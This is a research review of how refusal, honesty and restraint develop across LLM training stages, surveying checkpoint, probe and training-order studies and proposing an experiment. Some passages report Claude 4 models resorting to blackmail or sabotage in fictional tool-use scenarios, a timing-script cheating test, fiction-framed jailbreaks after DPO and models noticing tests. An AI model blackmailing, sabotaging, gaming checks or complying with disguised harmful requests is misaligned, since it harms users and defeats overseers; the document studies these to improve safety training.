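In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on every layer of each of 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Each probe was trained to separate, for example, true answers from false ones or toxic statements from harmless ones. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated.

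They also tested whether the finished chat model could use this information. They calculated a steering vector from the checkpoint halfway through pretraining. This vector is the average difference between the model's internal activity on truthful and untruthful text. Adding it to the chat model's activity while it answered raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39% to 73%. A vector from the chat model raised the share to 70%. So by the middle of pretraining, the model held information about truth that its chat version did not fully use.

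This study is now mainly of historical interest. High probe accuracy can also have trivial causes. For example, one of the study's five concepts of trustworthiness was whether a sentence contained letters in the wrong case, which a probe can detect without information about the sentence's meaning.

Maruyama and Pace show how misleading such cues can be. They used 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished Instruct model. At each checkpoint, they averaged the model's internal activity over harmful requests, in seven categories such as violence and financial crime, and subtracted the average for ordinary requests. They then tested how well the resulting direction ranked new harmful requests above new harmless ones.

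The direction separated harmful from harmless requests very well even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with random weights still responds differently to different words, so the direction could sort requests by vocabulary. When a language model reworded the test requests, some early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 (0.5 is chance), but the scores for violence and privacy hardly changed. The untrained model scored near chance only when the harmless requests were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure. On that test, the score rose fairly steadily during training. Depending on which harmless requests are used, the model can therefore appear to recognise harmful requests before its first update or only at some point during pretraining.

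Maruyama and Pace then added directions from six checkpoints to the Instruct model's activity. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its answers incoherent. Those from about step 100,000 onwards made it refuse more often in a fairly predictable way, and those from post-training checkpoints did so in much smaller amounts. Subtracting a direction reduced refusals only modestly, so refusal must depend on more than recognising harm. The figure of step 100,000 is approximate because only six checkpoints were tested. The experiment also shows only that the finished model can use a direction from that step, and the checkpoint itself might not have acted on it.

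Probes keep getting better at separating true statements from false ones until later in a model's training than the Amber results suggest. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained such probes on OLMo 3 checkpoints, using a million labelled examples. For the 7B model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 0.105 at the end of mid-training. For the 32B model, it fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.103 at the end of the main stage and 0.072 in the released base model. Mid-training cut the probe's error on the 7B model by almost a third with less than 2% of the tokens, although a falling learning rate may explain part of that gain.

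None of these studies can show a safety lag, because they measured what information a checkpoint contained rather than how it behaved. But they make it unlikely that models start refusing late in training simply because they cannot recognise harm until then.

#### Base models that already refuse

Some models also refuse before any chat training. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refuse about half of plainly harmful requests on average, compared with about nine in ten for their chat versions. The training data of the first two may include text from chatbots. LLaMA 1's data predates ChatGPT, but many of its refusals amount to saying that it does not know how to help, which is hard to distinguish from incompetence.

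*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compared several model families stage by stage, reports that the models almost never refuse harmful requests as base checkpoints but refuse them reliably after instruction tuning. If a base model already refuses half of harmful requests, however, the exposure-adjusted lag has to be measured from a point in pretraining.

### Supervised fine-tuning

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers for the later stages. The study tested twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on harmful requests from two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The model's Instruct branch answers directly, while its Think branch reasons in writing first. Another model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request.

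| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement in both branches had happened by the end of SFT. The base model's 39.0% does not mean it refused the other 61% of requests, since a text predictor also gives no real help when it rambles or continues the question. The SFT models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because this comparison included no harmless requests to test for over-refusal.

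These results show that the model had its base capabilities before it reliably refused to do harm. But the developer concentrated its refusal examples in SFT, and with only one checkpoint at the end of each stage, the results can't show how quickly refusal developed.

#### How quickly SFT changes a model

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saving a checkpoint every 100 or 500 steps depending on the dataset. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers per question. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

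They summarised the results with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is

drift time = (steps until the stance first comes within the margin of error of its peak or low point) / (total steps in the stage)

The SFT dataset determined which values Llama 3 3B adopted, and the values arrived early with both WildChat and Alpaca. When the model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change took place in the first 9% of SFT. When it trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15.

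Drift time is a flawed measure of timing because it comes out earlier when the test is less precise. Suppose a stance climbs steadily from 30% to 70% over the whole stage. If the margin of error is 10 points, the stance comes within that margin of its final value at 60%, so the drift time is 0.75. If the margin is 2 points, the drift time is 0.95. A fixed criterion would avoid this.

Preference optimisation usually changed the models less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effects as minimal, but one method (SimPO) raised support on climate change by 0.27, about 70% of the largest change they quote for SFT. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets tend to express the same values. When they built pairs whose answers expressed different values, preference optimisation did reshape the model's values. So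 the rule that SFT sets a model's values and later stages don't change them holds only for the usual kind of preference data.

The study gives some idea of how fast refusal might appear once a model sees direct examples, although a stance on immigration is not a safety behaviour. It has no capability curve to compare with the values. The researchers ran general benchmarks only to check that fine-tuning had not damaged the models.

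#### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison on much larger models in 2026. They applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL. They tested the models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. To test restraint, they used a task in which the model had to speed up a program without cheating the script that timed it. They also used automatic graders to check for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

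The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout. This surprised the team, which cautioned that the result might not apply to other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

The comparison has only two points, so safety could have fallen during the later stages and recovered before release. The safety behaviours may also have come indirectly from RL, if the SFT examples included answers written by earlier models that had been through RL. Because the team reported no capability scores, the results cannot show whether capability improved while safety stayed level. They are evidence against the idea that Gemini's safety behaviours cannot appear before RL.

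### The safety regression in OLMo

Latif and colleagues found that both branches of OLMo 3 7B gave more unsafe answers after DPO than after SFT. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) traced a similar regression to the preference data.

The researchers first predicted what a model would learn from the data. Each training pair in Dolci, the open dataset behind OLMo 3, contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The researchers ran a model over both answers and recorded which internal features were more active on the preferred one. A feature is a component of the model's activity that roughly corresponds to a concept, such as refusal or bold text. They predicted that DPO would strengthen features that were consistently more active on preferred answers. Across groups of related features, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation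 in how the model changed (*R*² = 0.9). A second version of the method, which looked for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, was less accurate (*R*² = 0.58).

The analysis found pairs in which the preferred answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as cover, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the work. One test prompt asked the model to imagine it was writing a thriller and had to describe a character who had illegally modified a gun. The SFT model refused, while the model trained on the preference data tried to help.

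DPO also raised general accuracy and lowered refusal of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two each from the OLMo and Llama families. According to Goodfire, the largest model was trained on a different preference dataset, Tulu 3, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci.

Bhalla and colleagues then changed the training to see whether the regression would go away. The most consistent method adjusted the reward according to how strongly an answer expressed refusal. Models trained this way refused more harmful requests and kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because it shows that the gain in capability did not have to come with the loss of refusal. The Allen Institute for AI has accepted the finding about its own data in a published account (Ai2, 2026).

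The amount of safety data does not explain the regression. In the tables of Ettinger and colleagues, one source of safety prompts supplied 10,957 prompts for the Instruct model's SFT and 2,203 for its DPO, or about 20% as many. Other sources shrank by similar proportions, with the main instruction-following source falling to 26% and a large coding source to 13%. Some of the examples instead changed in what they trained the model to do. A running count of relevant examples would miss this change, because it would count a pair that rewards compliance with a harmful request as safety exposure.

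The SFT models also refused more harmless requests than the DPO models did, so DPO may have made the models more willing to answer everything without making them worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Either way, the rise in harmful answers is a concern for misuse.

Goodfire had found a narrower example in OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but after DPO it answered them. These cases are good evidence that a safety behaviour can weaken while capability rises within one training run. This conclusion does not require measuring the two on the same scale.

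### Reinforcement learning

RL partly reversed the regression in OLMo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, where the unsafe rate fell after RL in both branches, but not on AILuminate. There, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint (9.8% against 4.8%). So whether the regression was temporary or lasting depends on the benchmark. The difference between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is also small for a benchmark that sampled one answer per request.

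The results for models that went straight from pretraining to RL varied even more. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The rate was 35.1% after RL on mathematics, 25.7% after RL on code and 10.3% after RL on following instructions. These models started from the same base model but had different training data and objectives, so RL had no single effect on safety here. A lower rate may not mean that a model is better at refusing. A model trained only on code might give a useless answer to a harmful request, which the judge would count as safe.

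The Think models' higher rates may partly reflect the way they answer. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8B model. If a developer introduces written reasoning partway through post-training, the new answering mode may make safety seem to decline at that point. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that harmless reasoning training can itself weaken refusals, even in models that still recognise the requests as harmful.

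#### A behaviour too rare to notice

Goodfire followed a single harmful request through the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, sampling many answers at several points.

| Point in the RL stage | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| Before it began | 0 in 50,000 |
| 5% | 0 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 300 |
| End | 1 in 100 |

No compliance in 50,000 answers means that the true rate was probably below 1 in 17,000, so it rose at least 170-fold. An ordinary test with 100 samples could easily have missed this, since it had a 28% chance of finding any compliance at the 30% point and a 63% chance at the end. The apparent timing of the change would then have depended mostly on how many answers the researcher sampled.

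To find the change sooner, Goodfire exaggerated the difference between the model before RL and the model 5% of the way through. The resulting model complied in 1 of 25 answers, which suggests that training had begun to push towards compliance well before this appeared in ordinary samples. The results come from one request in one small model, chosen to demonstrate the method, so they don't show how common such changes are.

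#### Failures that training left in place

A model may misbehave late in training because a recent stage taught it to or because no stage taught it not to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this for Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional scenarios where they had tools and a strong goal. It considered three explanations: safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, capability training might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

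Researchers concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour, since nearly all of that training at the time consisted of chat conversations without tools. A Claude model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it was continuing a story about another AI. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That training included no examples of chat or tool use, which fits the idea that the behaviour came from expectations formed in pretraining.

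The team also followed four snapshots of a smaller model through an RL run. One had received only general SFT, and the other three had first trained on documents about the constitution. Behaviour improved during RL in all four, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage over the first. Kutasov and colleagues took this as evidence that post-training had not created the problem. But the run used only RL environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it is a weak test of whether capability training has harmful side effects. They also say their methods might not prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

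If this explanation of the gap is right, models can learn refusal in chat and restraint with tools at very different times, because developers started teaching the two behaviours at different times. A checkpoint study that tested only chat would have recorded these models as having learned to behave safely.

The work also shows why the number of examples is a poor measure of exposure. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations much like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new responses to the same kind of scenario, which the model wrote with more reasoning about ethics, reduced it to about 3%. Researchers who counted both sets as equal exposure would conclude that restraint is hard to learn in one case and easy in the other.

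### Capability and safety over a whole run

The study of social bias by Yahia and colleagues comes closest to a complete comparison. It plots bias and three general language benchmarks through every stage of OLMo 2's training, from pretraining to RL. In the 1B model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps (about 7% of pretraining). General language scores began to level off around the same time. Bias then stayed roughly constant through mid-training and post-training, with small shifts in some categories.

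The researchers suggest that a model picks up stereotypes the same way it picks up language, by learning which words tend to occur together. In support of this, the model's preferences did not match the word associations in its training text at the start, but began to match them by step 2,000.

Here an unwanted tendency appeared along with the capability, and no later stage removed it, which looks more like a permanent shortfall than a delay. But the main tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, one stereotyped and one not. A model could learn in post-training to avoid stereotypes when responding to users and still give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Bias may seem fixed from early pretraining, while refusal changes so much during SFT, because the bias tests measure what the model predicts people will write and the refusal tests measure how it behaves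 as an assistant.

*SafeBranch* (2026) reports both safety and task success at successive checkpoints, but only for fine-tuning an agent that acts in a simulator. With one training method, safety dipped at step 70 before reaching its best level at step 90. With another, capability collapsed, and by step 60 the agent completed only 3 of 32 tasks. General capabilities can also decline, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found for recall in an OLMo 3 model during RL on code.

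Honesty has received the least attention. The truth probes show what information a checkpoint contains, but none of these studies tested whether a model's statements under pressure matched its own view at successive checkpoints. The evidence on restraint is nearly as limited and comes mainly from the Gemini comparison and the work on Claude.

The OLMo 3 7B results give an approximate timeline for refusal. The model had usable information about harm by about step 100,000 of pretraining and refused reliably by the end of SFT. DPO then weakened refusal while improving general accuracy, and RL restored refusal on one benchmark but not the other. The last part of this timeline is less certain because OLMo 3 models mention being tested more often as RL proceeds. The raw lag *L* is therefore positive for any dangerous skill that the base model already had. The adjusted lag *A* is unknown because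 nobody has published refusal scores from within SFT alongside a matched capability test. To learn whether refusal appears late for any reason besides the timing of safety training, researchers have to change that timing, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) did.

| Study | Behaviours | Stages | Order observed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Information about truth, toxicity and three other concepts | Pretraining | Probe accuracy rises early, then fluctuates | Probes may rely on surface cues |
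| Maruyama and Pace | Information about harm | All, mostly pretraining | Usable from about step 100,000, with the largest shift at SFT | Directions from only six checkpoints tested on behaviour |
| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Information about truth | Pretraining to post-training | Improves throughout pretraining and again in mid-training | No test of honesty |
| Latif and colleagues | Unsafe answers | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | Large improvement by the end of SFT, worse after DPO, mixed after RL | One checkpoint per stage and no harmless requests |
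| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on contested topics | SFT and preference optimisation | Values set early in SFT | Stances are not safety behaviours |
| Google DeepMind | Refusal, cheating, ethical dilemmas | SFT-only against production | Little difference | Two points and no capability scores |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Refusal and general accuracy | SFT to DPO | Accuracy rises while refusal of harmful requests falls | Refusal of harmless requests falls too |
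| Goodfire | Compliance with one harmful request | RL | Compliance appears between 5% and 30% of the stage | One request and one small model |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Blackmail, sabotage and similar acts | Document training, SFT, RL | Failures left over from pretraining, then improvement in RL | The RL run left out capability training |
| Yahia and colleagues | Social bias and language ability | All | Bias arrives with language ability and stays | Sentence probabilities may not reflect chat behaviour |
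| *SafeBranch* | Safety and task success | Fine-tuning | Safety dips and recovers, and task success can collapse | One seed and 32 tasks |

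## Changing when safety training happens to find the cause

OLMo 3 7B refused reliably only after SFT, when it already had its base capabilities, but its developer had saved most of the refusal examples for SFT. At least three explanations fit this order. Refusal may be quick to learn and have appeared late only because the examples came late. It may be harder to learn than the capabilities, so that it would have lagged even if training for both had started at the same time. Or it may depend on the capabilities, because a model that cannot understand a complicated request cannot tell whether the request is harmful. In that case, earlier refusal examples would have had little effect.

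Testing more checkpoints from the same run won't separate these explanations, because the run has only one start date for refusal training. Suppose refusal training starts at point *s* and the model then needs *d*(*s*) more training to reach the refusal criterion. Refusal arrives at

*t*S = *s* + *d*(*s*)

and one run provides a single value of *d*. The exposure-adjusted lag subtracts the start time, but it can't show what *d* would have been from a different start. If refusal is simply quick to learn, starting 20 points earlier makes it arrive 20 points earlier. If it has to wait for a capability, *d* grows by 20 points and refusal arrives no sooner.

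Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can get round this problem by changing the order of training, although developers often have reasons for putting capability first. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes an RL pipeline that trains general capability alone, then safety, values and capability together. Its developers had noticed that safety tended to fade if training on complex tasks followed safety training. They also thought a more capable model would understand instructions better and so avoid unsafe answers in complicated cases, which is a version of the third explanation.

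### What else changes with the start date

An ideal experiment would change only the start date and keep the data and the total amount of training the same. This is harder than it sounds. If safety examples arrive at a constant rate *r* from point *s* to point *e*, their total number is

*N* = *r*(*e* − *s*)

so an earlier start must change the amount, the rate or the end date as well. With the same rate and end date, the model gets more safety data. With the same amount and end date, the data are spread more thinly. With the same amount and rate, the lessons finish earlier and the model has longer to forget them. A study therefore needs at least two of these versions, and a conclusion about timing is much safer if it holds in both.

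Researchers should also use the same learning rate for early and late lessons, and vary the timing of capability training to see whether refusal depends on it. They should test every model again after further training, since the best schedule for learning a behaviour may not be the best one for keeping it.

### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Dylan Sam and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the timing of safety training. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on text that a filter had classed as safe. A fourth model, included for comparison, trained only on this filtered text throughout, so it isn't an untreated baseline.

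The safety data came in three forms. A language model rewrote some harmful web pages to keep the facts but explain the dangers. The most harmful pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, harmful text also contained a special warning token at random positions. SafeBeam, a safety-aware decoding method, relies on this token. It keeps ten candidate continuations of an answer and discards the half most likely to produce the warning token next. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely.

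The safest start date depended on the decoding method:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row came from an automated search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. After pretraining, the model that had read only safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. The differences between start dates were clearest after the fine-tuning on mathematics, which contained nothing harmful.

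Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language. SafeBeam, they suggest, instead needs a strong association between the warning token and harmful text, which builds up over the whole run. Their probes support this explanation for SafeBeam, as safe and harmful text were easier to tell apart in the internal activity of models that started safety training earlier, especially with the warning token.

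Early safety data did not reduce capability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% for the model given safety data from the beginning (the 0% start), 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for the model trained on safe text alone. More than half of the difference between the 0% and 60% starts comes from one trivia test, on which they scored 12.7% and 5.8%, so these averages are not enough to conclude that early safety training makes models generally more capable.

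#### Separating timing from amount

The models that started earlier also saw more safety data. The interventions covered 600 billion tokens of training in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data. That rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data always helps, but an intermediate amount could still work best, or the extra data might partly offset some harm from starting early.

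The experiment lacks a control that gives every model the same amount of safety data. Researchers could take the safety data that the 60% model saw in its last 240 billion tokens and give it to one model at the same rate during the first 240 billion tokens, and to another at 40% of that rate across all 600 billion. If the late start still produced the safest model, the amount of safety data could not be the reason. Another control should replace the safe-only text at the beginning with ordinary web text, because the starting point in this experiment also determined when a model was first trained on text about harmful subjects.

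The experiment also measured only finished models, so it can show which start date led to the safest result, but not how long refusal took to reach a criterion from each start. Its error bands reflect repeated sampling of answers and don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the pretraining.

### The same data, early or late

In a later experiment, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) held the amount fixed. They added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each comment responded to the text so far in the voice of an assistant whose values were set out in a constitution the researchers had written. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining. Another trained on them only in mid-training, where they appeared with their documents, but the researchers calculated the loss for those documents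 only on the comments, so both models learned from the same set of tokens.

With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the early model followed the constitution better after identical SFT. It also made cautious choices about 19 percentage points more often in moral dilemmas that its training had not covered. The late model showed no such improvement over models without the comments. But both models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, better than untreated models did, and the late model did at least as well as the early one.

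This is better evidence about timing than the start-date experiment. The rate still differed, though, because the early model's comments were spread over the whole run while the late model's were concentrated at the end. The dilemma test also compared the probabilities of two options, which may not match what a model would do with real tools.

For refusal, the result suggests that safety training can work as well late as early, so a raw lag may come from the timetable alone. The dilemmas, however, raise the possibility that some values become harder to instil later in training. In that case, *d* increases with *s*. A researcher who tested only the usual late start would find slow learning and might conclude that the behaviour is inherently hard to learn, even though an earlier start would have made it easier.

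#### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for early training. They added synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AIs chose an aligned action over a misaligned one. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, they reduced the share of misaligned choices on questions about similar situations from 45% to 9%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the share was still 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents.

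Other models received the documents only in mid-training, or only in a short extra stage covering the last 1% of base training. Before post-training, later insertion had the larger effect. After post-training, the rates were 13.2% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them only at the end. The first model was trained on more than ten times as many of these documents, so the late ones had a far larger effect per token. But the comparison can't show which timing is better for a fixed number of documents, and each condition had only one training run.

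These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose late model did not improve on the dilemmas. Differences between the tests may explain this. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each question in the larger part of their test, while the dilemmas did not resemble anything in the constitution-based training. Late training may be enough for situations it covers, and early training may matter more elsewhere. Nobody has tested this by giving both sets of models both sets of questions.

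Training on such stories may also have little effect on how a stronger model acts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the documents in mid-training for a model about the size of o4-mini, followed by reasoning training without any safety data. The expected differences appeared on the original multiple-choice questions but were smaller. On tests with tools, models trained on stories of aligned AIs, misaligned AIs or neither did about equally well. Showing that early training removes a safety lag therefore requires tests of behaviour as well as multiple-choice questions.

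#### Mid-training or SFT?

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same safety and reasoning examples. When they used the examples for SFT, attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time, no better than with standard reasoning SFT. Using them for mid-training instead gave a rate of 7.5%, which a round of SFT afterwards reduced to 5.4%.

The comparison between 22.8% and 7.5% is between two training methods, so it isn't evidence that earlier safety training works better. Both models started from the same finished base model and saw the examples immediately. Mid-training taught the model to predict every token, including the user's request, while SFT usually teaches it to predict only the answer. An experiment on timing has to use the same method at both points, because otherwise a difference in method could look like an effect of timing.

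### Testing again after later training

Which training schedule works best can depend on when researchers test the model. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) showed this with music data rather than safety data in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained small models on a fixed number of music tokens, varying the split between pretraining and a separate later stage. Models that saw all the music tokens in the later stage predicted music text best at first. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, models that had seen some of the music data in pretraining retained more of their ability to predict music text.

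They explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers. The strength of a feature is the product of one weight in each layer, *w*₁*w*₂, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other:

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ ∝ *w*₂ and ∂*L*/∂*w*₂ ∝ *w*₁

If both weights are zero when the later stage begins, neither can change, so the network has to learn the new material by altering features it already uses for other things. Fine-tuning on another subject then overwrites those features. A little early exposure gives the network separate features for the material, which later training does not change. Weights in a real model are rarely exactly zero, so this illustrates how early data could help but does not prove that it does.

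Whether early safety lessons last in this way seems to depend on the behaviour. Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The early models kept their lead on values, but the success rate of direct harmful requests rose in every model, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to about 2%.

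In contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal largely survived later training without safety data. After SFT on general data alone, their mid-trained Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 7.6% of attacks, compared with 5.5% when half of the SFT data concerned safety. Removing safety data and rewards from a later RL stage lowered the ordinary model's safety by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by only 1.4. The general SFT examples used the same reasoning format as the mid-training, which may have helped preserve what the model had learned. The chemistry examples had no such connection to the earlier training.

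#### When later lessons contradict earlier ones

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few later examples contradict the earlier training. Their models chose a crew for each trading voyage in an invented world, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice.

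When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so testing only its stated values would have missed the change.

When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents had much less influence on another Gemma model when it was trained with RL instead of SFT. Most conditions had only one training run, but the effect of the 164 examples was large and appeared across several models.

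Early safety training lasted longer in Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where a careless action can cause harm even though the request is legitimate. In one task, a user asks to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine without giving the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. After DPO on safety, it asked the user for the dose instead.

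Plaut trained four open models with DPO on safety and then helpfulness, in the reverse order, and on both together. The share of the safety gain that survived helpfulness training is

(safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

where "after both" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. On average, 84% of the gain survived. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived, depending on the strength of the training. Each figure averages three random splits of the tasks and two judge models, and each judge scored only models trained on the other's ratings. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, which would make safety look more durable than it is.

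The two studies reached different results on how easily later training overrides earlier lessons, but their later data differed. The 164 examples rewarded exactly what the charter forbade, while Plaut's pairs rewarded helpfulness regardless of safety, and helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in that data. The earlier lessons also differed, since Plaut's models had practised safe actions while the GLM model had mainly read about the charter. OLMo 3's preference data was closer to the 164 examples because it sometimes rewarded answers to harmful requests, and refusal fell there too. Later training can also override earlier lessons without directly contradicting them, as the chemistry training shows.

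These results make it risky to infer a lag from a model's final score. A low score at the last checkpoint doesn't show whether the model never developed a safety behaviour or developed it early and lost it shortly before the test. The results also suggest that gaps in training explain some apparent lags. All four of Plaut's models had already received safety training from their developers, yet they did badly on ToolEmu until they had practised with tools. Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Claude.

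### A minimal experiment

None of these studies varied the timing of safety and capability training separately and measured when each behaviour reached its criterion. A small experiment could do this with four groups of models.

The capability must be one that ordinary web text does not teach, so that researchers control when the model starts to learn it. An invented programming language would work, such as Baines and colleagues' Python 4, in which lines end with two semicolons and a truth value can be "Perhaps". The safety behaviour would be refusing to write harmful programs in the language while still attempting harmless ones. All groups would train on the same ordinary text, including simple conversations from the start so that early checkpoints can answer in a chat. Each group would get the same number of capability and refusal examples, at the same rate and learning rate, either from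 20% to 40% of training or from 60% to 80%.

Suppose the capability takes 5 points of training to reach its criterion. If only the timetable matters, refusal also takes 5. If refusal is harder to learn, it takes 15. If it depends on the capability, it takes 5 points once the model has that capability. The lag in each group, in percentage points of training, would then be:

| Capability lessons | Refusal lessons | Only the timetable matters | Refusal is harder | Refusal needs the capability |
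|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Late | +40 | +50 | +40 |
| Late | Early | −40 | −30 | Refusal not learned during its lessons |
| Early | Early | 0 | +10 | +5 |
| Late | Late | 0 | +10 | +5 |

The top row shows the usual order, where all three explanations predict a large lag. The reverse order is the best test of whether refusal needs the capability, because the model is trained to refuse before it can write the language. This comparison uses the same refusal test in every group, so it doesn't require a common scale. But the claim that refusal is harder depends on how the two tests compare, so researchers should check it with matched tests and a range of pass marks.

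Comparing the last two groups can also show whether refusal is easier to learn early or late. If refusal takes longer to learn in the early period, but the capability takes equally long in both, refusal probably depends on a more general ability that develops in between. If refusal takes longer in the late period, the model has become harder to teach. The results on moral dilemmas suggest this can happen.

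Researchers should test checkpoints at short intervals within each period, then again 20 points after the refusal lessons end, so that every group has had the same time to forget. They should repeat the tests after identical fine-tuning on harmless data. If a group learned refusal in time but lost it during fine-tuning, the problem is retention, and starting the lessons earlier may not help.

Five runs per group would make 20 in total. In the earlier example, lags vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 4. The average lag over the ten runs with simultaneous lessons would then have a standard error of √(52/10), or about 2.3 points. That precision is enough to detect a 10-point lag, but not to reliably distinguish a 5-point lag from none. To tell the last two explanations apart, researchers would rely mainly on the reverse order.

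The experiment would need a modest amount of compute. Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 chips for six or seven days per model, or about 5,000 chip-hours. Training on 100 billion tokens instead of 600 billion would take about a sixth of that, so 20 runs would need roughly 17,000 chip-hours. That is less than the 20,000 or so that Tice and colleagues used for each of their models.

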